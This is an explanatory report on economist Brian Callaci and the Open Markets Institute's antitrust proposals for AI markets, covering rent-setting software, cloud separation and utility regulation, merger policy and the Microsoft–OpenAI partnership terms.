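# Brian Callaci and the Open Markets Institute on competition policy for AI

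## Who is Brian Callaci, and what has he said about AI markets?

Brian Callaci is an economist who works on franchising, employer power and antitrust law (which covers monopolies, mergers and agreements between businesses). He is chief economist of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C. that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The institute wants governments to stop companies that rent out computing power from also owning AI models, regulate that computing power roughly as they regulate electricity, make suppliers serve all customers on equal terms, and police mergers and partnerships in the AI industry more strictly. Callaci's post ties him to these proposals, but his own published work is mostly about fast food, wages and housing. On AI, he has made only a handful of remarks and given one piece of testimony, about software that sets rents.

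### From union staffer to economist

Callaci earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and worked for two labor organizations, the Strategic Organizing Center and Workers United/SEIU, before he joined the Open Markets Institute, according to its staff biography, *Brian Callaci*. He told the podcast Pitchfork Economics in 2026 that he came to the subject of franchising through a minor staff job at the Fight for $15, the campaign for a $15 minimum wage. His boss there, who had come from the garment trades, where big brands subcontract the sewing to small factories that have no power to raise wages, told him to look at franchising. In graduate school, Callaci found that other economists saw franchising as an efficient way to run a business, while he saw it as a way to control people.

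He introduced himself on that podcast as the institute's chief economist, so he still held the post in 2026. His book on the subject, *Chains of Command*, came out that April.

### The quarrel over what antitrust is for

Callaci belongs to the antimonopoly school, whose members think competition law should limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. They are also called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the jurist who helped create the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice. Since the 1980s, American courts and enforcers have mostly applied a different approach, the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct mainly by its effect on prices, output and quality for buyers. In 1990, for example, the Supreme Court wrote that low prices benefit consumers regardless of how they are set.

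In *How Antitrust Can Help Tame Capital and Empower Labor*, Callaci and his usual co-author, Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, follow Louis Brandeis's approach. They argue that every market runs on rules, so the question is which rules and who sets them. They want rules that let a company grow through invention or real economies of scale, but not by selling below cost or exploiting its workers.

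Both schools condemn a plain price-fixing cartel, but they disagree about cases like a big retailer that pressures its suppliers to lower their prices. Shoppers pay less, so there is little to object to under a strict consumer welfare standard. Callaci and Vaheesan also consider the effect on the wages of the suppliers' workers, and cite an estimate that retailers' growing buying power accounts for about 10 percent of American wage stagnation between 1978 and 2014.

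An advantage of the consumer welfare standard is that a judge has only one group's interests to measure. The law professor Hiba Hafiz has argued that legal doctrine makes it hard to maximize the welfare of workers and consumers at once, and that workers who sue under antitrust law are likely to face this problem. In *The Limits of Anti-Monopsony Antitrust*, however, Callaci calls the standard "pro-corporate" and the Biden administration's break with it long overdue.

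### Control without responsibility

Callaci's central argument, much of it developed with Vaheesan, starts from a gap in labor law. A union can bargain with the company that employs its members, so workers at a Subway outlet can bargain with the local franchisee, who licenses the Subway name. But Subway sets the menu and the prices, which determine much of what the franchisee can afford to pay. David Weil, a former head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, named this kind of arrangement the "fissured workplace".

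Companies in these arrangements use contract clauses to get the control that ownership used to give them. Antitrust lawyers call these clauses vertical restraints, meaning limits that a business at one level of a supply chain places on a business at another. McDonald's uses them to control its franchisees' prices, suppliers and opening hours, and until recently used them to stop franchisees from hiring each other's staff. Amazon sets routes for vans that carry its brand but belong to other companies. Contract terms can also determine how disputes proceed. The American Prospect's review of Callaci's book (2026) described a Quiznos franchisee who spent $100,000 and 18 months fighting over a venue and arbitration clause before any court considered the merits of the case.

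On Pitchfork Economics, Callaci explained that franchisees hand over 10 to 20 percent of their sales and often can't change prices, hours or suppliers. That gives them an incentive to cut labor, about the only cost they still control.

Much of this was unlawful from the 1940s to the 1970s, when the Supreme Court generally refused to let companies run independent businesses by contract. A company that wanted that much control had to own the outlet and employ its staff, with the legal duties that followed. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 weakened workers' position by excluding independent contractors from the law that protects collective bargaining and by outlawing secondary boycotts, in which workers take action against a company other than their direct employer.

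Franchise companies then worked to change the antitrust rules. Robert Bork, who became a leading critic of those rules, spoke at their trade association's first legal strategy meeting in 1962. The breakthrough came in 1977, when the Supreme Court reasoned in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* that vertical restraints such as sales territories could make business more efficient. Callaci finds this striking because in most employment law, control is what makes someone an employer. The chains won the right to give orders under antitrust law but avoided the duties that normally come with it, which he calls "control without responsibility".

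Callaci and Vaheesan want the FTC to use its existing power over "unfair methods of competition" to restrict vertical restraints again. When the podcast's hosts asked Callaci for his three biggest changes, he put a stronger joint-employer rule first, antitrust second and, more tentatively, sectoral bargaining third. The joint-employer rule would make McDonald's responsible, along with the franchisee, for wages and union rights. Sectoral bargaining would follow the Californian model and bring together chains, franchisees, workers and public representatives. If antitrust law went back to the old rules, Callaci would expect more company-owned chains like Chipotle and Starbucks, and more restaurants that are actually independent.

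One reply is that chains need this control. Nick Hanauer, one of the hosts and a former franchisor, pointed out that the main thing a brand offers is consistency. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly. According to The Sling, the justices accepted vertical restraints as a guard against free riding, where one dealer benefits from the effort another puts into the brand. A franchise consultant who once sat on the trade association's board writes in MSA Worldwide's *Chains of Command* that courts, regulators and legislators have already sided with the industry on joint employment. Officials did rescind the Obama-era guidance, but a lost political fight is weak evidence about what happens to wages.

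There is some better evidence. *Vertical Restraints and Labor Markets in Franchised Industries* (Callaci, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used 530 digitized disclosure documents, in which chains set out their terms. Callaci says newer research by two of his co-authors finds higher wages where the franchisor grants a protected territory and so leaves more profit with the franchisee. As he describes it, this is a correlation, and chains that grant territories may differ from the rest in many other ways.

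### Who may act together

Antitrust law also determines who may cooperate with whom. Paul and Steinbaum treat this as its most basic function in *Antitrust and Coordination Rights*. According to The Sling, McDonald's franchisees can't agree not to hire each other's workers, but McDonald's can generally impose the same ban on all of them by contract. Callaci similarly complained on the podcast that the company may dictate terms to its franchisees, while the franchisees break the law if they bargain with it as a group.

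The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 shield much of employees' union activity from antitrust suits, and Callaci wants unions to make more use of antimonopoly politics. In *Labor Unions and the Problem of Monopoly*, Callaci (2023) challenges an old belief among trade unionists that big companies are good for them because an industry with few sellers is cheaper to organize and has larger profits to share. He examines what unions did in industries with many small employers. Elsewhere, he and Vaheesan use the example of garment making, where Brandeis brokered a settlement after a mass strike in 1909. Brandeis believed that a strong union would stop employers from competing by cutting wages and push them toward quality and efficiency.

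Callaci doesn't favor competition in everything. He and Vaheesan say collective bargaining is more effective against employer power than competition between employers, partly because breaking up large employers is "not often feasible". They were writing about labor markets, but the remark is somewhat at odds with his colleagues' enthusiasm for breaking up technology companies.

### The layers of the AI industry

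The AI industry has roughly four layers, and most arguments about competition in it concern the links between them. The bottom layer is chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones. In *The Corner Newsletter*, the institute's regular bulletin, Ahlman (2024) named TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as the cutting-edge manufacturers that Intel has to compete with. The same issue carried a figure from Max von Thun, the institute's Europe director, who wrote that Nvidia sells 88 percent of the world's GPUs, the chips used for most AI work.

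Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the next layer. They fill data centers with chips and rent out the processing power, which the industry calls compute. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to train foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Those products, called applications, are the top layer. They include chatbots, coding tools and even software that calculates what rent a landlord should charge. Some companies span several layers. Google is a clear case of vertical integration because it designs chips, rents out compute, trains its Gemini models and sells applications.

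The antitrust debate carries over to AI almost unchanged. In *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics, which is in the opposing camp, accepts that model development may stay concentrated but argues that AI makes it easier for small firms to enter downstream markets. The center considers the case for compulsory sharing weak because open-source components and ordinary contracts already give these firms broad access to what they need. An antimonopoly economist would ask what happens to that access when the supplier changes the contract.

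In the LPE Project's *What Do Franchisees Do*, Callaci attributes the franchisor's hold over franchisees to "short-side power". When people queue for something scarce, such as a job, a loan or a franchise license, whoever hands it out can choose among them. A cloud provider with more customers than chips would have the same power, though Callaci does not seem to have extended the idea this way himself.

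### His statements on algorithms

Callaci's known statements all concern the top layer, where companies use software to set prices or manage people. The earliest is from a September 2024 Harvard Business Review article on housing, which Ahlman's issue of the newsletter excerpted. In it, Callaci and Vaheesan wrote of a "landlord cartel orchestrated by RealPage", which sells rent-setting software, and called for antitrust enforcement against such practices.

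In April 2025 Callaci made the same case to the city council of Portland, Oregon, which was considering a ban on these products. Landlords give the software private data about their rents and vacancies, and it recommends what they should charge. According to Axios' *Portland City Council targets rent-pricing algorithms* (2025), the federal government and several states allege that competing landlords use each other's confidential data in this way to raise profits, which doesn't require them to contact each other. The impact statement in City of Portland's *Amend Affordable Housing Code to add prohibition of anti-competitive rental practices* compares this to the city's landlords meeting in a conference room to agree on rents. It also repeats RealPage's statement, quoted in the Justice Department's complaint, that landlords would "move in unison versus against each other".

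Callaci argued that the technology makes no legal difference. The Open Markets Institute's *Testimony to the Portland (OR) City Council by Chief Economist Brian Callaci* states that collusion between rivals is illegal "whether it happens in a smoke-filled room or on the internet". According to OPB (2025), he told the council that the institute had researched the tools' effect on rents in other markets, and he estimated that they cost renters an extra $25 a month.

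Collusion is already illegal, but plaintiffs in a price-fixing case normally have to prove an agreement, and landlords who each follow the same software can deny having made one. Portland's ordinance instead bans the use and sale of the software itself.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the cost to American renters at $3.8 billion in 2023 and called that a likely lower bound, but not every attempt to measure an effect on rents has found one. Prosper Portland, the city's development agency, reported that companies named in the rent-setting lawsuits manage 16 percent of multifamily units in the Portland area. It also warned that a ban might discourage investment in new housing.

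Portland's council didn't pass the ban until November. After RealPage sued Berkeley, California, over a similar law, Portland's councilors sent the proposal back to committee. Its sponsor, Angelita Morillo, told the Portland Mercury that it had enough votes to pass but that the city couldn't risk a multimillion-dollar lawsuit over free speech. Zielinski (2025) reported in *Portland City Council to vote on proposal to ban rent-setting software* that a revised version came back that autumn. The council added an exemption for small landlords and passed the ban by eight votes to two, to take effect 90 days later. Violators face fines of up to $1,000 a month, and tenants can sue.

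In 2026 Callaci discussed software that monitors workers. He said on *Pitchfork Economics* that McDonald's now knows which employee at which restaurant was five seconds too slow with a customer, and tells the franchisee to do something about it. He said the franchisee then fires the worker without needing to be told to. Callaci gave no source for this account, which he used to argue for a return to the antitrust doctrines of the 1960s and 1970s. He also discussed technology and surveillance on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. According to the podcast's summary, franchises "pioneered worker surveillance".

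Callaci's theory also applies to the software platforms behind gig work. In *Uber Drivers and McDonald's Franchise Owners Have a Common Enemy*, Vaheesan and Callaci group Uber drivers with franchisees and poultry growers, as people who carry the risks of owning a business and the burdens of having a job. NELP's *How Antitrust Law Supports Workers' Rights* uses their phrase about control without responsibility to describe platforms that decide which jobs a worker gets, what the customer pays and what the worker earns. The legal fit is imperfect because, as Sanjukta Paul noted on The Law of Work, a classic vertical restraint covers goods that one firm sells and another resells, whereas Uber claims only to connect riders with drivers.

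### Who signed what

A search of Callaci's articles, testimony and interviews found no set of proposals for AI markets signed by him and no statement by him on cloud computing, AI chips or foundation models, though some may exist. The chapter titles of *Chains of Command* don't mention AI either. The only AI-related measure that clearly carries his name is the ban on rent-setting software. Portland's documents describe that software as AI.

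The rest, including the proposals for the cloud, comes from the institute or from named colleagues. Readers can easily credit Callaci with their work, because the Open Markets Institute's page of his work includes whole newsletters on subjects such as Intel's troubles and a breakup of Google. Austin Ahlman wrote the Intel article. Montoya (2025), in *The Corner Newsletter*, wrote about the Justice Department's plan to break up Google and its consequences for AI. The same issue mentions Callaci's testimony against a Minnesota bill that would have exempted research staff from the state's ban on noncompete clauses. In September 2026 the institute issued a comment to the FTC, *OMI Urges FTC to Crack Down on Surveillance Pricing*, and that autumn it published a report, *Right of Way*, which calls for breaking up Google Maps and the driverless-car company Waymo.

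## How would cloud computing be separated from AI models and regulated?

Max von Thun has written most of the institute's proposals for the cloud, with several co-authors but not with Callaci. The first, *AI in the Public Interest* (November 2023), described how large AI systems strengthen the biggest technology companies in markets such as search and cloud computing. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) examined possible remedies in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*. *AI and Market Concentration*, an expert brief by von Thun, Courtney Radsch and Michelle Nie, summarized these remedies for American, British and European governments. In March 2025, the institute gave the White House much the same advice in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), which responded to a call for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Two months later, von Thun and Claire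 Lavin wrote *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a report on the cloud alone.

These proposals would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google give up their cloud businesses, but leave many details open. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) wrote a complete bill of this kind for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. The paper cites the institute's reports often, but its bill differs from the institute's plans on some points.

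### How concentrated is the cloud?

The institute usually says the three companies hold two-thirds of the world market, which is slightly above newer estimates. Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, cites Synergy Research Group estimates of about 58 percent in 2020 and 63 percent by 2025. That share is large but not unusual. According to Ramzanali, the top three US airlines also have 63 percent of their market, and the top three US broadband providers have 68 percent.

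*Dark Clouds Ahead*, a paper from the center-right American Action Forum, argues that the cloud market is still competitive because it falls below the level that regulators call "highly concentrated". Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Ramzanali gives slightly older shares of 31 percent for Amazon, 24 for Microsoft and 11 for Google, whose squares add up to 1,658 points. The threshold in the 2023 federal merger guidelines is 1,800. Smaller companies would add a few points, so the Forum is right that the market falls below the threshold, but by a narrow margin.

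The institute's main objection, more than market share, is that the companies that rent out compute also sell AI in competition with their own customers. Ramzanali reports that the FTC found one large cloud provider had given a big AI partner priority over a startup for scarce chips. This is what the institute fears, though one case doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Where the line would run

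The reasoning behind structural separation is that a data center owner without its own AI models would have none to favor. Von Thun and Hanley apply structural separation first to the cloud. They also suggest that governments could separate foundation models from operating systems, and chips from the cloud.

Callaci and the Open Markets Institute prefer a breakup to rules about conduct, because such rules need constant monitoring and companies find ways around them. In 2013, for example, the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise to show Windows users a choice of browsers.

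The institute's submission to the White House asks the FTC and the Justice Department to seek divestment when they find monopolistic behavior. This route is slow. The European Commission took seven years to decide its case about Google's shopping service, and the appeals lasted until 2024. Congress could instead order a split without proof of a violation, as it did in 1906 when it separated railroads from coal mines.

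Ramzanali's bill would bar cloud companies from owning, controlling or holding a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses an AI model, an AI application or software delivered over the internet. The ban would take effect twelve months after the bill became law and cover every company that rents out basic computing infrastructure, or platforms for building software on it. A beneficial interest means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions, so a minority stake could count. The separated companies couldn't share directors or staff. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

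The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the law. Anyone it protects could also sue for three times their losses.

Amazon would have to give up Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft would have to give up Azure, and Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to give up Google Cloud. Because the bill has no size threshold, it would reach well beyond the dominant companies that the institute has in mind. It would also split Oracle, which rents out computing power and sells business software. The ban extends even to businesses that merely use an AI model, so a cloud company could hardly share an owner with an ordinary retailer. Ramzanali defends the lack of a threshold by arguing that few small businesses take part in this market.

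The bill also exempts computing that a company runs only for itself, which leaves a large gap. Meta could keep building data centers for its own models. Google could presumably keep the ones it uses to train Gemini, as long as it stopped renting them out. Ramzanali accepts that some vertical integration would survive. Worse, companies with scarce chips might leave the rental market, which would make compute harder to get for the startups the law is supposed to help.

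A breakup wouldn't necessarily hurt shareholders. They would own shares in two companies instead of one, and Ramzanali cites business and finance experts who think Amazon and AWS would be worth more apart, partly because some customers don't like renting computing from a competitor.

### Why a split could raise prices

A breakup doesn't by itself make anything cheaper. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how it can do the opposite.

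Suppose the price of an AI service is P = 180 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold. Each unit needs compute that costs 60 to provide, and the model company has other costs of 20 per unit.

If one monopolist owns both the cloud and the model, its total cost is 80 a unit and its profit at price P is (P − 80) × (180 − P). Profit is largest when P is halfway between 80 and 180, so the monopolist charges 130 and sells 50 units.

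If the company is split into a cloud monopolist and a model monopolist, and the cloud company charges w for compute, the model company's cost is w + 20. The model company sets its price halfway between that cost and 180, at 100 + w/2, so it buys 80 − w/2 units of compute. The cloud company's profit is (w − 60) × (80 − w/2), which is largest when w is 110. The final price is then 155, and sales fall to 25 units.

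Economists call this double marginalization. Each company adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Customers pay more, and the two companies' combined profit falls from 2,500 to 1,875.

| Market | Price of compute | Final price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist owns cloud and model | none (internal) | 130 | 50 |
| Separate cloud and model monopolists | 110 | 155 | 25 |
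| Cloud monopolist, competing model companies | 110 | 130 | 50 |
| Compute at cost, one model monopolist | 60 | 130 | 50 |
| Compute at cost, competing model companies | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Competition between model companies removes their markup, but this only brings the price back to 130. For the price to reach 80, regulators must also make the cloud company sell compute at cost. This is why advocates of separation also call for rules on access and price.

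A final price of 80 would leave nothing to pay for the data centers. If they had fixed costs of 1,600, the cloud company would need to charge 80 for compute to break even, and the final price would be 100.

The real cloud market has three big sellers and several smaller ones, so markups should be smaller than in the illustration. The illustration also leaves out the benefit that advocates care about most, which is that developers might invent more if they didn't depend on a rival for compute. That benefit could easily outweigh a higher price, but it's much harder to measure.

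### Equal terms for every customer

Von Thun and Hanley base their nondiscrimination rule on common carrier law, which requires businesses such as railroads and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair and reasonable terms. Their rule would cancel cloud deals that give one AI developer exclusive or preferential access to compute.

In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) think American states might be able to regulate cloud providers as common carriers without Congress, because judges can declare a business a common carrier under the common law. Ohio's attorney general sued to have Google declared one, and the Open Markets Institute filed a brief in support. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues say efforts like Ohio's have run into trouble because search results differ from user to user. They consider the cloud an easier case, since compute is a uniform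 product that a provider can meter.

The Vanderbilt bill would forbid cloud companies to discriminate between "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service, including in favor of companies they invest in. It also bans some specific practices:

- discounts for volume or for committing to spend a certain amount
- free credits and trials for new customers
- bundles of cloud services with unrelated products
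- priority for affiliates when supply is short
- the use of customers' private data to make other business decisions

Providers would have to publish all their prices and their policies on refusing service.

Some of this would hurt the companies it is meant to protect. Startups often get their first computing power through free credits, which the bill would end. Ramzanali objects to the credits because they reach customers just as they are making long-term choices, and then lock them in. Published prices might also help three large sellers keep their prices in line with each other. Callaci made a similar point to Portland's council about landlords and their software. Unlike the landlords' data, which was private, the cloud prices would be visible to everyone, including customers who want to bargain.

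The institute also sees equal treatment as a protection for free speech. In its White House submission, it notes that Amazon cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 and Parler, a right-wing social network, in 2021. But a duty to serve has always had exceptions. Von Thun and Hanley note that railroads could turn away drunks and suspected thieves. Lawmakers would have to decide which customers cloud providers could refuse.

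### Who would set the price?

Equal prices can still be high, since the cloud monopolist in the illustration could charge everyone 110. Ramzanali's bill has "Utility-style" in its full title, but it doesn't set rates or give anyone the power to set them. Its ban on volume discounts could even make double marginalization worse. Separate companies can often avoid the second markup with a contract in which the buyer pays a fixed fee and then gets each extra unit near cost, which is a kind of volume discount.

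The Open Markets Institute wants cloud providers regulated as public utilities. Its cloud report calls for a dedicated regulator that would require providers to serve all customers on fair terms and report their environmental effects, and would also audit them and run stress tests. The tests would address the danger that a failure at one company could stop hospitals, banks and government offices at once. Human error caused outages at both AWS and Azure in October 2025, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology.

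The institute asks for "fair, transparent, and non-discriminatory access and pricing". Utility commissions have traditionally read "fair" to mean that a company may recover its costs plus a reasonable return, which in the illustration would give a final price of about 100 rather than 80. Setting such a price is harder for compute than for water because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. A regulator would have to guess how fast to write them off, and a wrong guess would either overcharge customers or discourage investment.

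Nie and colleagues would start with the states, whose utility commissions already oversee electricity. Nie had left the institute by the time the article came out. The article compares the cloud to 19th-century railroads, which secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers paid the full rate. The commissions would enforce open pricing, equal treatment and interoperability. Since a data center in one state can serve customers in all the others, 50 commissions with 50 sets of rules would probably be hard to manage.

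Nie and colleagues describe public utilities as "essentially legal monopolies" under government oversight, but the institute wants more companies to enter the cloud market. If a regulator holds prices close to cost, a newcomer has less reason to build a data center. Nondiscrimination rules don't have this drawback and may suit a market with three big sellers better than full rate regulation does.

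Europe has gone further than the United States. In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on companies designated as "gatekeepers". Two concern whether AWS and Azure qualify, according to the IE Center for the Governance of Change's *The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026). In the Open Markets Institute brief *Taming the Hyperscalers*, Von Thun and George Colville call for faster decisions on both and a separate investigation of Google Cloud. They also want a central European regulator and either full separation or "functional" separation, in which the parent company keeps the cloud business but must run it separately from its other businesses.

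### Moving between clouds

Equal treatment helps customers less if they can't leave their cloud provider. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" to move data out, but not to bring it in. Each also has its own tools, which customers' staff have to learn and their software has to work with. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, adds that cloud companies use their power in office software to sell cloud services by bundling the two.

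The institute wants rules requiring portability, so that customers can take their data elsewhere, and interoperability, so that services from different companies work together. Von Thun and Hanley hope this would keep foundation models from being tied to one company's cloud. In its expert brief, the institute also calls for interoperability between the models themselves.

Vanderbilt's bill would ban egress fees and make providers hand over data without undue delay. Every year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would list the types of products that must work across clouds. Ramzanali imagines a life-science company that keeps its data on AWS, analyzes it with Azure's tools, trains a model on cheaper chips at CoreWeave, a smaller provider, and runs the model on Google Cloud.

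Rules can't remove all the obstacles to switching cloud providers. Large datasets take a long time to move, whoever pays for it. Providers would probably recover the cost of moving them through their general prices, so customers who stay would pay for those who leave. Still, making it easier to switch is the least risky part of the program. It could lower the price of compute through competition, without a breakup or a regulator who has to guess the right rate.

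### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some of the support for utility regulation comes from the idea that AI tends toward monopoly anyway. The law professor Tejas Narechania argued this in 2022 and developed the case for regulation with Ganesh Sitaraman, another law professor, in 2024. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two.

AI seems to fit this pattern. Training a model costs far more than answering one more question, so the average cost falls as more people use it. The developer of a popular model also gathers data from its users, which can improve the model and attract more users. These advantages might make an early leader impossible to catch.

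Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, published in the online companion to the Minnesota Law Review. They argue that the fixed cost must be compared with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, but forecasts of OpenAI's revenue for 2025 exceeded $13 billion. That leaves room for several companies to cover their training costs.

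Latecomers can also get close to the leaders for much less money. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which easily beat GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, but reply that others can now copy the method without repeating the research. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They write that railroads wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

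They respond to the argument about user data by saying that AI has changed since Narechania made it. Developers now improve "reasoning" models largely by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever worked. A company doesn't need a billion users to get the well-designed problems this requires.

I find most of this persuasive about models, but the evidence on fast followers is weaker than it looks.

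GPT-4 was 21 months old when V3 came out, so beating it didn't mean V3 had caught up with the leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite a November 2024 magazine article for their claim that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind. In late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, still trail the best closed ones by some months. That is close enough to limit what the leaders can charge for last year's abilities. But a few months is a long time when models improve this fast, and customers with difficult work may pay a lot for the newest one.

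Goldstein and Salib don't mind if AI model companies earn temporary profits, because these reward innovation and followers soon compete them away. They would leave the model market alone for now, and they think regulating it as a utility would be a "disaster" because nobody can predict which line of research will succeed.

An antimonopolist could accept all of this and still want to regulate the cloud. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis, and they agree that the markets for cloud computing and chips look considerably more concentrated than the market for models. Most businesses that use open models still depend on the cloud because they need to rent chips to run them. Cheap models may also make the cloud more profitable. In the illustration, when competition eliminates the model companies' profits, the cloud monopolist earns 2,500, as much as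 the integrated company used to make.

However, vertical integration sometimes creates competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own AI chips now challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly. A rule separating chips from the cloud, which von Thun and Hanley suggest, would force Google to sell or spin off its chip business, one of Nvidia's few serious rivals. That business might not do as well without a guaranteed customer.

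## How would AI mergers and partnerships be policed?

Stricter merger control is the only one of the institute's main proposals for AI on which Callaci has published much himself. His two articles on it, both from 2023, don't cover AI, but the first opens with a technology deal, Meta's purchase of Within, which made a fitness app for virtual-reality headsets. The FTC sued to stop the deal because Meta might otherwise have entered the market as a competitor. A judge accepted Meta's argument that it wouldn't have built such an app itself, and the FTC gave up in February 2023. In *Curbing Merger Mania*, Callaci (2023) still took some comfort from the ruling, because the judge agreed that a merger can be illegal if it removes a potential entrant.

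### "Build, not buy"

Callaci argues that a company that can't buy its rivals has to spend its money on new plants, research and products instead. His main example is Bethlehem Steel, which built a modern mill in Indiana after the government stopped it from buying Youngstown Sheet & Tube in 1958. Bethlehem had previously said that building such a mill was impossible. From about 1945 to 1980, American authorities all but banned large companies from buying competitors, suppliers or distributors, and Callaci partly credits this policy for the growth of those years.

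Callaci would model merger policy on the Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines, in which the department reasoned that a company can normally achieve economies of scale by expanding on its own. He faults the guidelines mainly for ignoring mergers between companies in unrelated businesses.

In 2023 the Biden administration published draft guidelines under which the government would probably challenge a merger that gave two rivals more than 30 percent of a market. In *Biden Trustbusters Display Timidity in Proposed Merger Crackdown*, Callaci and Vaheesan asked for a threshold of 15 percent, and perhaps less for the largest corporations. They also wanted the agencies to tell big companies that their acquisitions "won't be tolerated". The final guidelines, published that December, adopted neither proposal and kept the 30 percent test. *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines*, by Sandford and Wong-Ervin,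 notes that they largely followed the draft.

There is fairly good evidence that mergers rarely make companies more efficient. Callaci cites a 2016 study of manufacturing, and ProMarket quotes its authors' summary. Plants became no more productive after a merger, but their markups of prices over costs rose by 15 to more than 50 percent, depending on the comparison group. There is much less evidence for his claim about growth. The postwar boom had many causes, and Callaci himself mentions very high taxes on top incomes and an effective ban on share buybacks.

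Some critics say the 2023 guidelines are too vague. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* argues that they let officials choose their criteria from case to case. A flat 15 percent limit would at least be predictable.

Neither of Callaci's articles discusses startups, whose investors often hope to sell to a bigger company. Google bought the British AI lab DeepMind for $400 million in 2014. Under Callaci's rules, DeepMind might have become an independent rival to Google or run out of money.

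A market share test also does little about the most important AI deals, because a cloud provider and a model developer sell different things and may have no combined share to measure. The warning to the largest companies would cover more deals, but it concerns acquisitions, and big technology companies have mostly signed partnerships with AI developers instead.

### Deals short of a merger

Von Thun and Hanley suspect that companies choose partnerships partly to avoid merger review. They want authorities to block harmful acquisitions instead of accepting promises about future conduct. They also want authorities to look beyond shares and voting rights for signs of control, such as large transfers of data, a duty to use the investor's technology, or mass hiring. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection without buying the company.

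EU merger law applies to an investment only if the investor has "decisive influence", which usually means holding half of the voting rights or the power to block major decisions. British law requires only "material influence", which the authorities associate with a stake of 25 percent or more. Von Thun and Hanley suggest that the EU move toward the British test. Where merger law doesn't apply, they propose using the laws against anticompetitive agreements to cancel partnerships.

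American law already covers purchases of part of a company. The institute's best precedent is a 1957 case about du Pont, which sold paints and fabrics to carmakers and owned 23 percent of General Motors. The Supreme Court held that the stake violated the Clayton Act because it threatened to shut other suppliers out of GM's business. A cloud provider that owns a quarter of one of its biggest customers is in a similar position. The age of an investment is no defense, since du Pont had bought its shares about 40 years before the ruling.

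### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has since put in about $13 billion. The two companies have rewritten their agreement several times, most recently in April 2026. The table combines the press reports that von Thun and Hanley used in 2024 with OpenAI's later announcements (2025, 2026). "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.

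| Term | 2024 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | reportedly up to 49% of the for-profit arm | about 27%, worth $135 billion | still a "major shareholder" |
| OpenAI's purchases of compute | from Microsoft's Azure cloud | $250 billion more from Azure, but free to use other clouds | Azure stays the "primary" cloud |
| Sales of OpenAI's models to developers | on Azure only | on Azure only, until AGI | on any cloud, but first on Azure |
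| Microsoft's license to the technology | exclusive | exclusive until AGI, extended to 2032 | non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Payments to Microsoft | reportedly 75% of profits | a share of revenue until a panel confirms AGI | the same share until 2030, up to a cap |

The exclusivity terms between Microsoft and OpenAI were the easiest to challenge. Von Thun and Hanley argue that when OpenAI had to use Azure, other cloud providers couldn't compete for its business, which probably raised prices. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the models also left those providers without a popular product. A court would treat both terms as exclusive dealing and ask how much of the market they closed to rivals. Most of this exclusivity has now ended. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. OpenAI's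 $250 billion commitment to Azure remains, but it would be hard to prove that the commitment shuts out competitors when they are signing huge contracts with OpenAI themselves.

The financial terms are another problem because Microsoft profits when OpenAI does. Suppose Microsoft's own model could win a customer who now pays OpenAI $100. OpenAI gives Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the April agreement, so Microsoft would lose $20. If OpenAI would have kept another $30 as profit, Microsoft's share of that, based on its 27 percent stake in OpenAI, would be worth about $8. Microsoft would therefore give up $28 by winning the customer, before counting any lost cloud sales. If it expected to make $30 from the customer itself, it would have little reason to compete.

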